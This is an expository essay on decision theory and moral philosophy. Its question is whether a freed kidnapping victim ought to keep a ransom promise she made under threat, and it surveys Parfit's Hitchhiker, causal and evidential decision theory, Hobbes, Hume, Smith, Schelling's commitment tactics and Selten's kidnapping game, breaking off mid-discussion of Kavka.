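# Paying a Threatener After the Threat Is Over: Commitment, Policy and One-Shot Choice in Decision Theory

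## The released captive and the question of paying

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. One problem in the field is whether to pay a threatener after the threat is over, when the promise to pay was made under threat and the threatener can no longer enforce it. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether such promises bind. Decision theorists ask the narrower question of whether keeping one could be rational for a person who already has everything the promise was going to get her.

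In the simplest version of the case, a kidnapper wants a ransom of 1,000 from a woman he is holding, but she has no money with her. He will release her if he believes she will send the money later. Otherwise, he will leave her to die, which she counts as a loss of 1,000,000. She promises to pay, he believes her, and he lets her go. She is now at home with the 1,000 in her account. No court will enforce the promise, and the kidnapper has no way to reach her. Nobody else will ever learn whether she paid, and she and the kidnapper will never meet again. Should she send the money?

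The gap between the benefit and the payment comes from a story in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The narrator's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver a great reward for a lift home, to be paid when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so his promise cannot be sincere. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) later added the figures of 1,000 and 1,000,000 to a version of this story, using money to represent how much the agent cares about each outcome. The released captive is in much the same position as the traveller, except that she would be paying the person who put her in danger.

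### What the stipulations remove

A real person in her position would have many reasons both to pay and to refuse, most of them irrelevant to the puzzle. The details of the case are meant to exclude the irrelevant ones.

The first question is whether the kidnapper can enforce payment. If the kidnapper could sue the released captive or send someone to her door, paying the 1,000 would protect her from that, and she could treat the ransom like any other bill. The driver in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, says he doesn't want the bother of small claims court and wants to know whether the traveller will pay without it.

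Because the payment is secret, it can't affect the merchant's reputation. If it were public, she might pay 1,000 to be known as someone who keeps her word, or refuse so as to be known as someone who never pays criminals. Secrecy also removes the main public argument against ransoms, that each one encourages the next kidnapping, because no other kidnapper will hear about this one. That argument is strong in ordinary cases. According to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, news of quick, large ransoms spreads fast and sets off kidnapping booms, and in Somalia a few very high payments led to an explosion of piracy that took a military intervention to stop.

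The kidnapper will know whether the money arrived, and he might take the payment as a reason to kidnap somebody else. The case must therefore also assume that he is giving up kidnapping whatever happens and that her 1,000 will not fund any further crime. Under these assumptions, the objection that he will kidnap again does not apply.

People who deal with each other every month have an ordinary reason to keep today's promise, because breaking it would spoil next month's deal. The captive and the captor never meet again, so the captive doesn't have this reason to pay.

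Arbital concedes that most readers would pay because they are honest, then considers a purely selfish agent. The released captive need not be selfish, but the figures have to cover everything she cares about. If the guilt of breaking her word would be worse for her than losing 1,000, she does better by paying and there is no puzzle. The 1,000 is therefore her net loss from paying, after counting guilt, relief and any pleasure in cheating a kidnapper. A philosopher could still hold that her promise gives her a reason to pay regardless of what she wants, and the stipulations don't settle that.

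The released captive is left with a one-shot choice, meaning one that affects no later dealings, reputation or incentives. Her only remaining reason to pay is the connection between what she does now and what the kidnapper believed about her when he let her go.

### Threats, offers and policies

Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply with a demand, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline against which to measure "worse" and "better", and philosophers disagree about how to choose it. The two cases here are fairly clear. The kidnapper proposes to leave the woman worse off than if he had left her alone, so he is threatening her. The driver in the desert did not break the traveller's car and proposes to make the traveller better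 off, so he is making an offer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* distinguishes a bare announcement of harm, such as "I'm going to kill you", from a claim that ties the harm to the listener's conduct in order to get her to act. The literature on coercion uses the word "threat" only for the second kind. By that usage, the threat has ended once the captive is safely home, because the kidnapper has only her promise and can no longer tie any harm to what she does.

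A policy assigns an act to each situation an agent might observe. The captive might be in a cell with cash in her pocket and a demand to hand it over, or at home after promising to pay. She can pay or refuse in each situation, so she has four possible policies. One is to refuse in the cell but pay from home.

An agent can judge a policy or an act ex ante, before she learns which situation she is in, or ex post, after she has learned it. Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, applies this distinction to whether a country should forbid ransoms. She imagines kidnappers who want only money, who nearly always free a hostage when someone pays and nearly always kill one when nobody does. A ban that everyone observed would deter most of these kidnappings, but anyone already held hostage would desperately hope that her own country had no ban. Finkelstein doubts that a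 person choosing ex ante would favour deterrence, because that person also has to weigh how terrible captivity would be and how much she would want to be able to pay for her release. She adds that a state might get the same deterrence by raising the penalty for kidnapping.

For the released captive, "ex ante" could mean either during her captivity or before the kidnapping. Being someone who will pay later helps her once she is captive, because it gets her released, but it may be very bad for her before then if kidnappers choose victims who they think will pay. This ambiguity doesn't arise for the traveller in the desert, because the driver didn't cause the breakdown in the hope of a reward.

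A precommitment is a step that fixes or constrains a later choice. If the captive could have signed an irrevocable transfer order in her cell, she would have had no decision left to make at home. In the case as described, she had no way to precommit.

### What the two standard theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both rank acts by expected utility. For each possible outcome, the agent multiplies its value by the probability that it would result from the act, and then adds up the products. Yudkowsky and Soares write the shared formula as

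EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o ; x) · U(o)

where a is the act, o an outcome, U(o) its value, and x everything the agent has observed so far. The hooked arrow stands for "if she did a, the outcome would be o". The two theories differ over how to read it.

An evidential decision theorist reads it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the observations and the act:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o)

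A causal decision theorist imagines reaching in and setting the act, written do(a), so that only the things the act causes can change with it:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) · U(o)

CDT has other formulations, including one by David Lewis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. In Lewis's version, the agent lists the hypotheses K about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, and computes Σ P(K) · U(K & a) for each act a. The formulations agree in cases as simple as this one. In the encyclopedia's terms, EDT favours the auspicious act, the one that would be the best news, while CDT favours the efficacious act, the one that does most to bring about a good outcome.

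The released captive's observations x include the fact that she is at home, so the probability given x that she got out is 1 whether she pays or refuses. If being free with her money intact has value 0, being free after paying has value −1,000. EDT therefore assigns −1,000 to paying and 0 to refusing. CDT assigns the same values, because nothing she does at home can cause her to be back in the cell. Under both theories, she keeps the money.

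This agreement depends on her knowing that she is free. Suppose the kidnapper predicts with 99% accuracy whether a captive will pay, and she must decide whether to authorise the transfer while blindfolded in his van. He has already decided, based on his prediction, whether to drive her home or back to the cell, but she doesn't know which. Under EDT, paying is strong evidence that she is on her way home. Its expected value is −1,000 − (0.01 × 1,000,000) = −11,000, against −990,000 for refusing, so she pays. Under CDT, she refuses, because paying can't change where the van is going and makes her 1,000 poorer either way. If the blindfold comes off outside her house before she pays, the EDT agent refuses too. Yudkowsky and Soares count this kind of reversal against EDT, and point out that in a closely related puzzle an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold.

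Paying can be worthwhile before the release. Suppose she did have 1,000 in the cell, and the kidnapper demands it before he unlocks the door. Let q be the chance that he frees her if she pays, and r the chance that he frees her if she doesn't. Paying is worth it when (q − r) × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, that is, when it raises her chance of release by more than one in a thousand. After her release, q and r are both 1, so paying doesn't raise it at all.

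The same reasoning covers a benefactor, which gives four cases.

| | Payment before the benefit | Payment after the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefactor** | A driver wants 1,000 in hand before taking a stranded traveller to town. CDT and EDT: pay. | The driver takes the traveller to town on a promise of 1,000. CDT and EDT: refuse. |
| **Threatener** | A kidnapper wants 1,000 in hand before he unlocks the door. CDT and EDT: pay. | The kidnapper lets the captive go on a promise of 1,000. CDT and EDT: refuse. |

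The recommendations differ between the columns but not between the two rows. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same pattern in their examples: agents following CDT or EDT refuse to pay the driver once they reach the city, but pay a blackmailer while payment can still stop the damage. Many people would be inclined to do the reverse, rewarding the rescuer and defying the criminal. If that inclination comes from gratitude or anger, the figures already include it, and neither theory gives further weight to who deserves the money.

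### A promise the kidnapper cannot believe

Once the captive is home, refusing to pay saves her 1,000. But being someone who would refuse harms her earlier, while she is still captive. If the kidnapper knows that she follows CDT or EDT, he can do the calculation above and conclude that he gains nothing by letting her go. She can do it too, so she is lying when she says "I will pay", and a kidnapper who reads faces well will notice. She dies because she cannot make a believable promise to pay 1,000. A captive who reliably follows either theory therefore gets home only if the kidnapper has misjudged her.

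Being a payer can be better even if the captor is not an especially good judge of who will pay. Let a be the chance that he releases a captive who will in fact pay, and b the chance that he releases one who won't. Being a payer costs 1,000 × a on average and saves 1,000,000 × (a − b), so it is better to be a payer whenever a − b is greater than a/1,000. Arbital makes the same point without the algebra, noting that being a payer may be worthwhile even when a driver is only fairly good at reading faces, if the traveller would give up 1,000 for a real improvement in his chance of survival.

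A captive who follows CDT or EDT can see all this from the cell. If the kidnapper would otherwise certainly leave her to die, she would pay up to 999,000 for a device that forced her to send the 1,000. Defenders of CDT don't see this as a problem for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their position using Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the chooser to leave behind a smaller, visible sum. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the small sum, and still hold that actually leaving it is irrational. By the same reasoning, the captive had good reason in the cell to become someone who pays, but has no reason to pay once she is home. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably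 as if one had precommitted. Much of the disagreement over the released captive is about whether the benefits of having a disposition or policy make it rational to perform the particular act it calls for.

The question of whether to give in to a live threat is easily confused with the question of whether to keep a promise to pay once the threat is over. If the captive has cash in the cell, paying buys her freedom, and the argument for refusing is that a kidnapper who foresaw her refusal might have left her alone. After her release, paying gains her nothing, and the argument for doing so is that, while she was captive, a promise the kidnapper could believe would have saved her life. An agent could consistently refuse to pay under threat but keep a promise to pay afterwards, or pay under threat but later break a promise.

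## Promises to pirates and robbers, from Cicero to modern moral philosophy

Long before decision theory existed, philosophers and lawyers argued about whether a promise made to escape a threat binds the person who made it. The answer doesn't follow from the fact that paying leaves the captive 1,000 worse off, or from the fact that she got home only because the kidnapper believed her promise.

### Pirates and lawful enemies

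Cicero argues in *On Duties* (44 BC), book 3, section 107, that a man who promises pirates a ransom for his life and then doesn't pay it commits no fraud, even if he swore an oath. He writes that "a pirate is not included in the number of lawful enemies" but is everybody's enemy, and that no pledge between a pirate and anyone else is binding.

This argument doesn't depend on duress. Cicero discusses pirates while defending Regulus, a Roman commander whom the Carthaginians had captured in Africa. They sent him to Rome on his oath that he would return if the senate did not give back some noble prisoners. Regulus advised the senate to keep the prisoners, then went back to face torture. His critics said that an oath extorted by force should not have bound him. Cicero replies that nobody can force a brave man, and that Regulus had sworn to a legitimate enemy under laws of war that both sides shared.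 He also admires the tribune Pomponius, who swore at sword point to drop a prosecution and then dropped it. Cicero therefore thinks that an oath made under threat of death is binding unless the status of the person making the threat cancels it. The captive's kidnapper looks much more like a pirate than a Carthaginian, so on his view she owes the kidnapper nothing.

Cicero's exception for pirates is a little awkward, since a few lines earlier he warns that anyone who thinks a pledge to a faithless person is no pledge may just be looking for a loophole for perjury. He would also have rejected the decision theorist's version of the case, because he held that nothing can be to a person's advantage unless it is morally right.

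The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the exception for pirates in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), book 3, chapter 19. In his general account of promises under fear, in book 2, chapter 11, he argues that a person who promises out of fear still consents, because she prefers promising to the alternative. The promise therefore binds her unless civil law cancels it. But a promisee who unjustly caused the fear must repair that wrong by releasing her from the promise if she wishes. On this account, the captive has a real debt and the kidnapper has a duty to cancel it. This result is close to Cicero's verdict in her case, but it would differ if she had made the promise to an innocent third party, who would have no wrong to repair.

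### Fear as a motive like any other

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes made a much stronger case for the ransom promise. He starts from the state of nature, where no common power keeps people in order and each person judges for herself what her survival requires. In chapter 14 he writes that "Covenants entered into by fear, in the condition of mere nature, are obligatory." A covenant here is a contract in which at least one party is trusted to perform later. His first example is a promise to pay an enemy a ransom.

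Hobbes thinks a promise made from fear is still voluntary. In his view, people act voluntarily for the sake of some good to themselves, and the captive promises money to save her life. In an earlier work, he saw no reason why an act done from fear should be less firm than one done from greed.

The promise is also one side of an exchange, in which the captive receives her life and her captor is to receive money. No law in the state of nature forbids her to give an enemy money, so she may lawfully promise it, and Hobbes holds that she may not lawfully break a promise she may lawfully make. But she could not bind herself to stand still while someone killed her, because she could not be aiming at any good to herself.

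Hobbes agrees that fear voids many covenants in the state of nature, but he means the fear that the other party won't perform. When two enemies both promise to perform later, whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and any reasonable suspicion that the other won't voids the deal. The suspicion must come from something that happened after the promise. The captive's fear of death doesn't qualify, because it was already there when she promised and didn't stop her. She also can't fear that the kidnapper will fail to do his part, because he has already done it. Her promise is therefore the kind Hobbes considers binding.

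Hobbes applies the same reasoning to prisoners of war whose captors trust them to send a ransom, and to a weak prince who makes a bad peace with a strong one. Inside a commonwealth, he says, someone who promises money to a thief must pay "till the civil law discharge me", so a captive doesn't have to keep such a promise if her country's law voids it.

Hobbes's earlier work adds an argument from consequences. He asks who would trust a prisoner to go and find his ransom, rather than kill him, if being spared did not bind him to his promise. The kidnapper's captive faces the same problem, because her life depends on making a promise the kidnapper can believe. The argument gives captives as a group a good reason to want such promises to bind, but it doesn't show that any one captive gains by paying after she is safe.

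In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 2, section 5), David Hume accepts that "force is not essentially different from any other motive of hope or fear", but he draws a very different conclusion from this. He compares a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee with a man who promises money to a robber. Both promise in order to stay alive, yet people think that only the surgeon's patient has to pay. If the obligation came from the promiser's act of will, Hume reasons, the two promises should bind equally. He infers that the obligation comes from a convention that people maintain because it serves the public interest.

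The public interest might separate the two cases, since payment encourages both surgery and robbery but only surgery serves the public. But it can also favour paying a threatener, as in Hobbes's example of the prisoner of war, if captors kill the people they can't trust. Both arguments concern the usefulness of a general practice, and one secret payment to a kidnapper who is retiring anyway doesn't affect that practice.

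### Hobbes's reply to the Fool

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers someone he calls the Fool, who accepts that covenants exist and that breaking them is unjust. The Fool asks whether injustice might still be reasonable for a person seeking her own good, particularly when the gain puts her beyond the reach of other people's blame and power. A released captive fits this description well.

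Hobbes narrows the dispute before he replies. He defends keeping a covenant only where some power can enforce it or where the other party has already performed. The kidnapper has performed, so the defence ought to cover the captive. (The same chapter also ties the validity of covenants to a civil power that can enforce them, which is hard to square with binding ransom promises in the state of nature.)

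Hobbes's reply starts from the principle that whether an act is reasonable depends on what the agent could foresee, so a breach that happens to turn out well may still have been a foolish risk. In a state of war nobody can survive by her own strength, so everyone needs confederates, people who have joined together for defence. A person who breaks a covenant declares that she thinks doing so is reasonable. Confederates who understood this would not take her in or keep her, so she could live among them only through their mistakes. She can't reasonably count on those mistakes to keep her alive, so breaking the covenant is against reason.

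Hobbes doesn't use numbers, but his argument is easy to apply to the released captive with them. Let p be the chance that possible confederates find out she broke her promise, and L her loss if they then exclude her. If she refuses to pay, she saves 1,000 but loses p × L on average. If exclusion is as bad as death, L is 1,000,000, and she should pay whenever p is greater than one in a thousand. This is a fairly good argument for keeping most covenants, and it gives even people who care nothing for justice a reason to keep them.

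In the released-captive case p is zero, so the argument gives her no reason to pay. A secret breach doesn't declare anything to anybody.

Hobbes could answer that nobody is entitled to treat p as zero, as his remarks about counting on other people's errors suggest. This may well be sound advice for a real kidnapping victim, who can't be sure that a secret will stay secret. But it only denies that she could know p was zero, and doesn't settle what she should do if it was. A very small p wouldn't make paying the better choice anyway. If p were one in a million, her average loss from refusing would be 1, and she would save 1,000.

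It is also unclear how large L would be if people did find out. Confederates have good reason to avoid someone who cheats the people who help her, but they may not mind that she cheated a kidnapper, and some might think better of her for it. Hobbes rejects exceptions for heretics and habitual covenant-breakers because, he argues, a fault serious enough to cancel a covenant should have prevented it from being made. That argument is about whether the covenant binds, but his reply to the Fool depends on how other people would actually react.

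In chapter 14, Hobbes says that words alone are too weak to hold people to their covenants. He thinks they can be strengthened only by fear of the consequences, whether from God or from other people, or by pride in appearing not to need to break one's word, which he considers too rare to rely on. A captive who reasons like the Fool has nothing to fear from other people and has set aside the fear of God. If he still pays, he would have to be one of the rare people moved by pride, and his pride could not depend on anyone seeing him pay.

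### What the promiser owes herself

Adam Smith gave this sort of pride much more weight. In part 7 of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he considers a traveller who promises money to a highwayman from fear of death, and separates what the robber may claim from what a good man would think he ought to do. No judge should enforce the promise, and the robber can't complain of any injury if the traveller breaks it, because the traveller could justly have killed him. But the traveller might still owe something to his own honour and respect for truth.

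Smith reports that some writers on cases of conscience, including Cicero, Pufendorf and Hutcheson, thought the promise deserved no regard, while others, including some of the early church fathers, thought it binding. His own answer depends on the sum. He thinks a gentleman who promised a highwayman five pounds and didn't pay would deserve some blame. But he thinks it would be absurd to hand over a hundred thousand pounds, even for a man who could afford it, and wrong to ruin one's family to keep such a promise. Smith doubts that any precise rule could set the dividing line between these cases. He still thinks that when such promises are broken, even for the best of reasons, it is "always with some degree of dishonour to the person who made them".

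His position therefore allows that the captive has some reason to send the money even though the kidnapper has no right to it, a view the others mostly leave out.

### The modern dispute over coerced promises

Saprai (2019) reports in *Promising Under Duress* that the dominant view among philosophers is that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right to performance and the victim no new reason to perform. Chwang defends this view in *On Coerced Promises* with a case very close to the released captive's. A mugger finds that his victim has no money, so he makes her promise at gunpoint to post him some the next day. Chwang stipulates that the mugger is about to leave the country for good, because if he could come back and hurt her, the case would just be a slow mugging, and calling her commitment a promise would add nothing.

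Chwang's main argument is that people value promising because it lets them take on obligations voluntarily, by themselves. Someone else foists a coerced promise on the promiser, so treating it as binding wouldn't serve this purpose. He compares promising to consent, since nobody thinks a patient's coerced consent gives a dentist permission to drill. He also rejects the idea that a coerced promise has some moral force that the wrong of coercion outweighs. He thinks it has none, because the principle that people should keep their promises applies only to uncoerced ones.

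Chwang distinguishes coercion by a person from pressure of circumstances. If a diabetic urgently needs sugar and promises to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for orange juice today, her promise is binding even though she had little choice. By the same reasoning, the traveller's promise to the driver in the desert would be binding and the captive's promise to the kidnapper would not. CDT and EDT treat those two payments alike. Chwang's distinction therefore supports the common inclination to reward the rescuer and defy the criminal, but only on moral grounds, since what the payer gets for her money is the same in both cases.

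One objection is that victims may sometimes be better off if coerced promises are enforceable, because a mugger who can't get a reliable promise might kill instead. Chwang replies that a mugger who knew promises were worthless might walk away, and that exceptions for desperate cases would encourage criminals to make their threats worse. He adds that enforcement is a matter for courts and that his claim is about morality. These are reasonable points about law, but they don't fully answer the objection, because moral obligation can partly substitute for legal enforcement. The captive's kidnapper won't walk away and leave her unharmed. If she is someone who does what she thinks she ought to do, he could believe a promise that morally bound her, and she would have every reason to want to be able to make one.

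Chwang's opponents mostly argue from examples. John Deigh defends the promise a losing army makes when it surrenders, Margaret Gilbert defends the promise to marry in a shotgun wedding, and David Owens defends the promises that parents and judges extract from children and criminals by threatening punishment. Chwang gives much the same answer to all of them. The person making the demand can usually still punish later, so the example is one of coerced action. If he can't, it matters whether he had a right to punish. If he had no right, he was making a threat, and Chwang sees nothing odd in the promise having no force. French citizens considering resistance to Nazi Germany, for example, did not have to worry about having promised to surrender. If he did have the right, then sparing the other party in return for a promise was an offer, and the promise binds because nobody coerced it.

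The answer works well against the idea that everyday surrenders and punishments prove that coerced promises bind. It works less well against someone who already thinks that an army does at least some wrong when it breaks a wrongly extracted surrender. Chwang mainly replies that a counterexample has to be less controversial than the thesis it attacks, which shifts the burden of proof without showing that the person is mistaken.

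Seana Shiffrin, as Saprai describes her view, takes a position between the two sides. She agrees that the coercer gets no right, but thinks the victim can acquire a new reason if the victim initiated the promise and the coercer didn't dictate it. She thinks such a promise can open the way to moral progress between them, even in bad circumstances. Saprai thinks Shiffrin should have rejected the dominant view altogether. If Shiffrin is right, it matters whether the captive proposed sending the money or merely repeated what the kidnapper told her to say, which makes no difference to CDT or EDT.

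Chwang also argues that coerced promises are usually poor evidence of what the promiser will do. People say "I promise" at gunpoint whether or not they mean it, so the mugger learns very little from hearing it. Chwang allows an exception for a victim who bluffs badly and whose facial tic would give her away. He regards this as atypical, and he is probably right about ordinary muggings. But the exception applies when the kidnapper reads faces well, so the general unreliability of coerced promises doesn't settle the released captive's case.

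### An agent who cares about keeping her word

If Hobbes is right and Chwang is wrong, the captive has an obligation to pay. But paying is instrumentally rational only if it promotes what she cares about, and she may not care about her obligations. Some philosophers would say that she is then ignoring a reason that applies to her whatever she wants, and is irrational in a broader sense. CDT and EDT don't address this, because they take an agent's values as given and evaluate acts only by how well they serve those values.

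If she does care about keeping her word, the obligation can affect the calculation through her values. The released captive's 1,000 already allows for any such concern. But a real captive may care enough about her word to pay, and then it matters exactly what she cares about.

A captive who cares only about keeping promises that bind needs an answer to the dispute between Hobbes and Chwang, or at least a probability that her promise binds. If keeping a binding promise is worth 5,000 to her and she thinks it 30% likely that this one binds, paying has an expected moral value of 1,500, so she should send the 1,000. At 10%, the expected value is 500 and she should keep the money. Another captive might feel, like Smith's gentleman, that any broken promise is a stain on her, whoever extracted it. She only needs to ask whether the stain is worse than losing the money, not settle the philosophical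 question, which is why she might pay five pounds and refuse to pay a hundred thousand.

Caring about her word also helps her while she is still in the cell, so someone designing an agent might want it to dislike breaking promises. But this helps only if the promised payment is small enough. If she would find breaking her word as bad as losing 600, a kidnapper who knows this will believe her promise to pay 500 but not a promise to pay 1,000.

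Chwang notes that a mugger may find it worth demanding a promise because his victim may not know, or may not accept, that the promise has no moral force. The same ignorance could save a captive's life, because if she believes that her promise binds her, and cares enough about that, she can sincerely say that she will pay. A captive convinced by Chwang would need some other reason to pay before she could sincerely say so.

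## Making promises and threats believable: Schelling, Selten, Kavka and Parfit, 1956–1984

Philosophers from Cicero onwards mostly asked whether the captive's promise binds her. In the 1950s, the American economist Thomas Schelling asked the more practical question of how she could get her captor to believe it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that negotiators can often do better by giving up some of their freedom to choose. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

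### Schelling on commitment

One of Schelling's examples is a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000. The house is worth $20,000 to him and the seller knows this, so she won't believe him if he says that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with somebody else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total. He can truthfully tell the seller that he won't go higher, and she has to accept his offer or lose the sale.

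Schelling adds that the bet may be less secure than it looks, because the seller could find the person the buyer bet with and offer them a small sum to cancel it. A commitment is strongest when the seller cannot reach anyone who could release the buyer from it.

Threats can also be hard to believe. A shopkeeper who threatens to match a rival's price cut may just be describing what he would do anyway, but a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way would damage his own car and gain nothing. Schelling points out that this driver never has an incentive to carry out the threat, but does have an incentive to bind himself to carry it out, because if the threat works he won't have to. He might stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent who earns a fee for carrying out the threat and bears none of the costs. He could also pretend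 to want revenge so badly that he doesn't care about the damage, though Schelling thinks this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. If the other driver ignores the threat anyway, the commitment is the only reason to ram him, and both drivers would like to find a way out of it.

A potential victim can use similar tactics if she acts early enough. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he has no way to contact the hostage's family. Schelling therefore suggests a law that would confine the family as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admits this may be impractical. Kidnappers who knew about the law would have less to gain from taking anyone. But he warns that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the other side has already committed itself to the threat.

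Schelling introduces promises with a company's legal right to be sued. A company that could not be sued would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts, because lenders and partners would have no assurance that it would keep its promises. He then describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both would gain if the prisoner could bind himself to silence. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

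This solution changes what the prisoner will want to do once he is free. The released captive could have done the same in her cell by telling the kidnapper a secret that she would pay more than 1,000 to protect. She would then have had an ordinary reason to send the ransom. Schelling doesn't discuss what a prisoner should do if he gets home without having bound himself.

Another of Schelling's remedies is to break a bargain into small steps. Two people might each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Both may be tempted to cheat, but if they take turns making small contributions, neither ever risks more than one contribution. This wouldn't help the captive, because the kidnapper can't divide her release into small steps.

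Schelling also notes that people are sometimes safer if they can't make enforceable promises. A secret ballot stops a voter from selling her vote, but also protects her from anyone who would force her to vote a certain way. Similarly, if no captive could make a believable promise to pay later, kidnappers would have no reason to seize people who carry no cash.

Someone whose threat works never has to carry it out, but someone whose promise works has to keep it. The driver who commits himself to ramming other cars might never scratch his own. If the captive commits herself to paying and the kidnapper believes her, she will certainly lose 1,000.

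### Selten's kidnapping game

Game theorists use backward induction to work out which threats and promises are believable. They start with the last decision in a game, find what the player making it would choose, and work back to the earlier decisions, assuming that everyone foresees the later ones. The kidnapper reasons this way when he concludes that he would gain nothing by freeing his captive.

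The method rules out some Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill his hostage unless the family pays, and the family plans to pay. Given his plan, the family would do worse by refusing. The kidnapper loses nothing by planning to kill, because the family pays and he never has to act on the plan. These plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even if killing the hostage after a refusal would bring him no money and lengthen his prison sentence.

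The German economist Reinhard Selten thought this was unreasonable and proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) explain in *Kidnapping model* that the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. In a game like this one, a subgame is everything that follows from a particular decision point, even one the players never reach. The kidnapper's plan fails the test because he would do better to free the hostage once the family had refused.

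The captive's promise fails even the more basic test. If the kidnapper plans to free her and she plans to pay, she will reach the point where payment is due, so she would do better by planning not to pay.

Real families pay ransoms, and *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten 1976) presents a game in which they do so even though every player can reason backwards. As Iqbal and his colleagues restate it, the kidnapper and the hostage's family play as follows.

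1. The kidnapper decides whether to kidnap anyone. If he doesn't, the game ends and both sides get 0.
2. If he does, he demands a ransom D.
3. The family offers an amount C, which can be anything from 0 to D.
4. With probability α = a(1 − C/D), the kidnapper kills the hostage even though this is against his own interest. The constant a is between 0 and 1.
5. Otherwise, he makes a rational choice between freeing the hostage for C and killing the hostage.
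6. The police catch him with probability q, whichever he did.

| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| He frees the hostage and escapes | C | −C |
| He frees the hostage and the police catch him | −X | 0 |
| He kills the hostage and escapes | −Y | −W |
| He kills the hostage and the police catch him | −Z | −W |

W, X, Y and Z are positive amounts, and Z is at least as large as X. The family gets 0 in the second row because the police return the ransom.

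The kidnapper's rational choice at step 5 comes last, so the solution starts there. His expected payoffs are:

Free the hostage: (1 − q)C − qX

Kill the hostage: −(1 − q)Y − qZ

Freeing the hostage is always better, even if the family offers nothing. The family therefore has to worry only about the irrational killing at step 4. A larger offer costs more but makes that killing less likely, and the family's expected payoff is −(1 − α)(1 − q)C − αW. The offer that maximises this is the full demand, as long as the demand is no higher than

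D* = [a / (1 + a)] × [W / (1 − q)]

Above D*, the family offers less as the demand rises, and offers nothing once the demand reaches [a / (1 − a)] × [W / (1 − q)]. The kidnapper does best by demanding D*. His expected payoff is then aW/(1 + a) − qX, and he carries out the kidnapping if this is above zero.

Suppose the family values the hostage's life at 1,000,000, the police catch one kidnapper in five, and a is 0.1. The kidnapper demands about 113,600 and the family pays in full. If he had demanded more than about 138,900, the family would have offered nothing. Kidnapping is worthwhile for him unless capture would cost him more than about 454,500.

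If a were zero, the family would offer nothing, and the kidnapper would only be risking arrest. But even if a is only 0.01, he can demand about 12,400. In equilibrium the family pays in full because he might kill the hostage if they offered less. Full payment makes α zero, so he never kills anyone.

If the police improved and caught half of all kidnappers, the demand in this example would rise to about 181,800, because the family would be more likely to get its money back. The kidnapper would still keep about 90,900 on average, but he would face a greater risk of punishment, so kidnapping would become less attractive.

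Selten doesn't explain why the kidnapper might act against his own interest. He assumes a value for a and a simple formula linking it to the family's offer. But in his model, the kidnapper makes more money when a is higher, and he never has to kill. He therefore has a selfish reason to become more dangerous, if he can and the family will notice.

In Selten's game, the family pays when the hostage goes free, so nobody has to trust a promise to pay later. But the hostage could benefit from a similar tendency to act against her interest. If the kidnapper thinks there is a 30% chance that she will foolishly send the 1,000 once she is home, her promise is worth 300 to him. He will free her if that is more than he expects to lose by releasing her. Unlike Selten's kidnapper, though, she may actually lose money through her foolishness.

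Iqbal and colleagues change the model by letting the chance of capture depend on what the kidnapper does with the hostage. If he is more likely to be caught after a release than after a killing, he may rationally choose to kill. This could be true of Schelling's kidnapper, whose prisoner might inform on him. Suppose the kidnapper's utility is −100 if he is caught, −10 if he kills the prisoner and escapes, and 0 if he frees the prisoner and escapes. Suppose also that the police catch him half the time if he frees the prisoner but only 20% of the time if he kills him. Without a ransom, his expected utility is −50 from freeing the prisoner and −28 from killing him. If the prisoner could make a believable promise of silence that reduced the risk of capture after a release to 20%, the expected utility of freeing him would rise to −20, and the kidnapper would let him go without a ransom.

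### Kavka on intending and acting

Selten assumed that his kidnapper might act against his own interest. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka wondered whether a rational person could intend to do so. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing probably wouldn't work, because its enemy would find out through spies or leaks. But if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that the nation is right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. He thinks deterrent intentions are unusual because they can do great good by influencing other people, and if they succeed, nobody acts on them.

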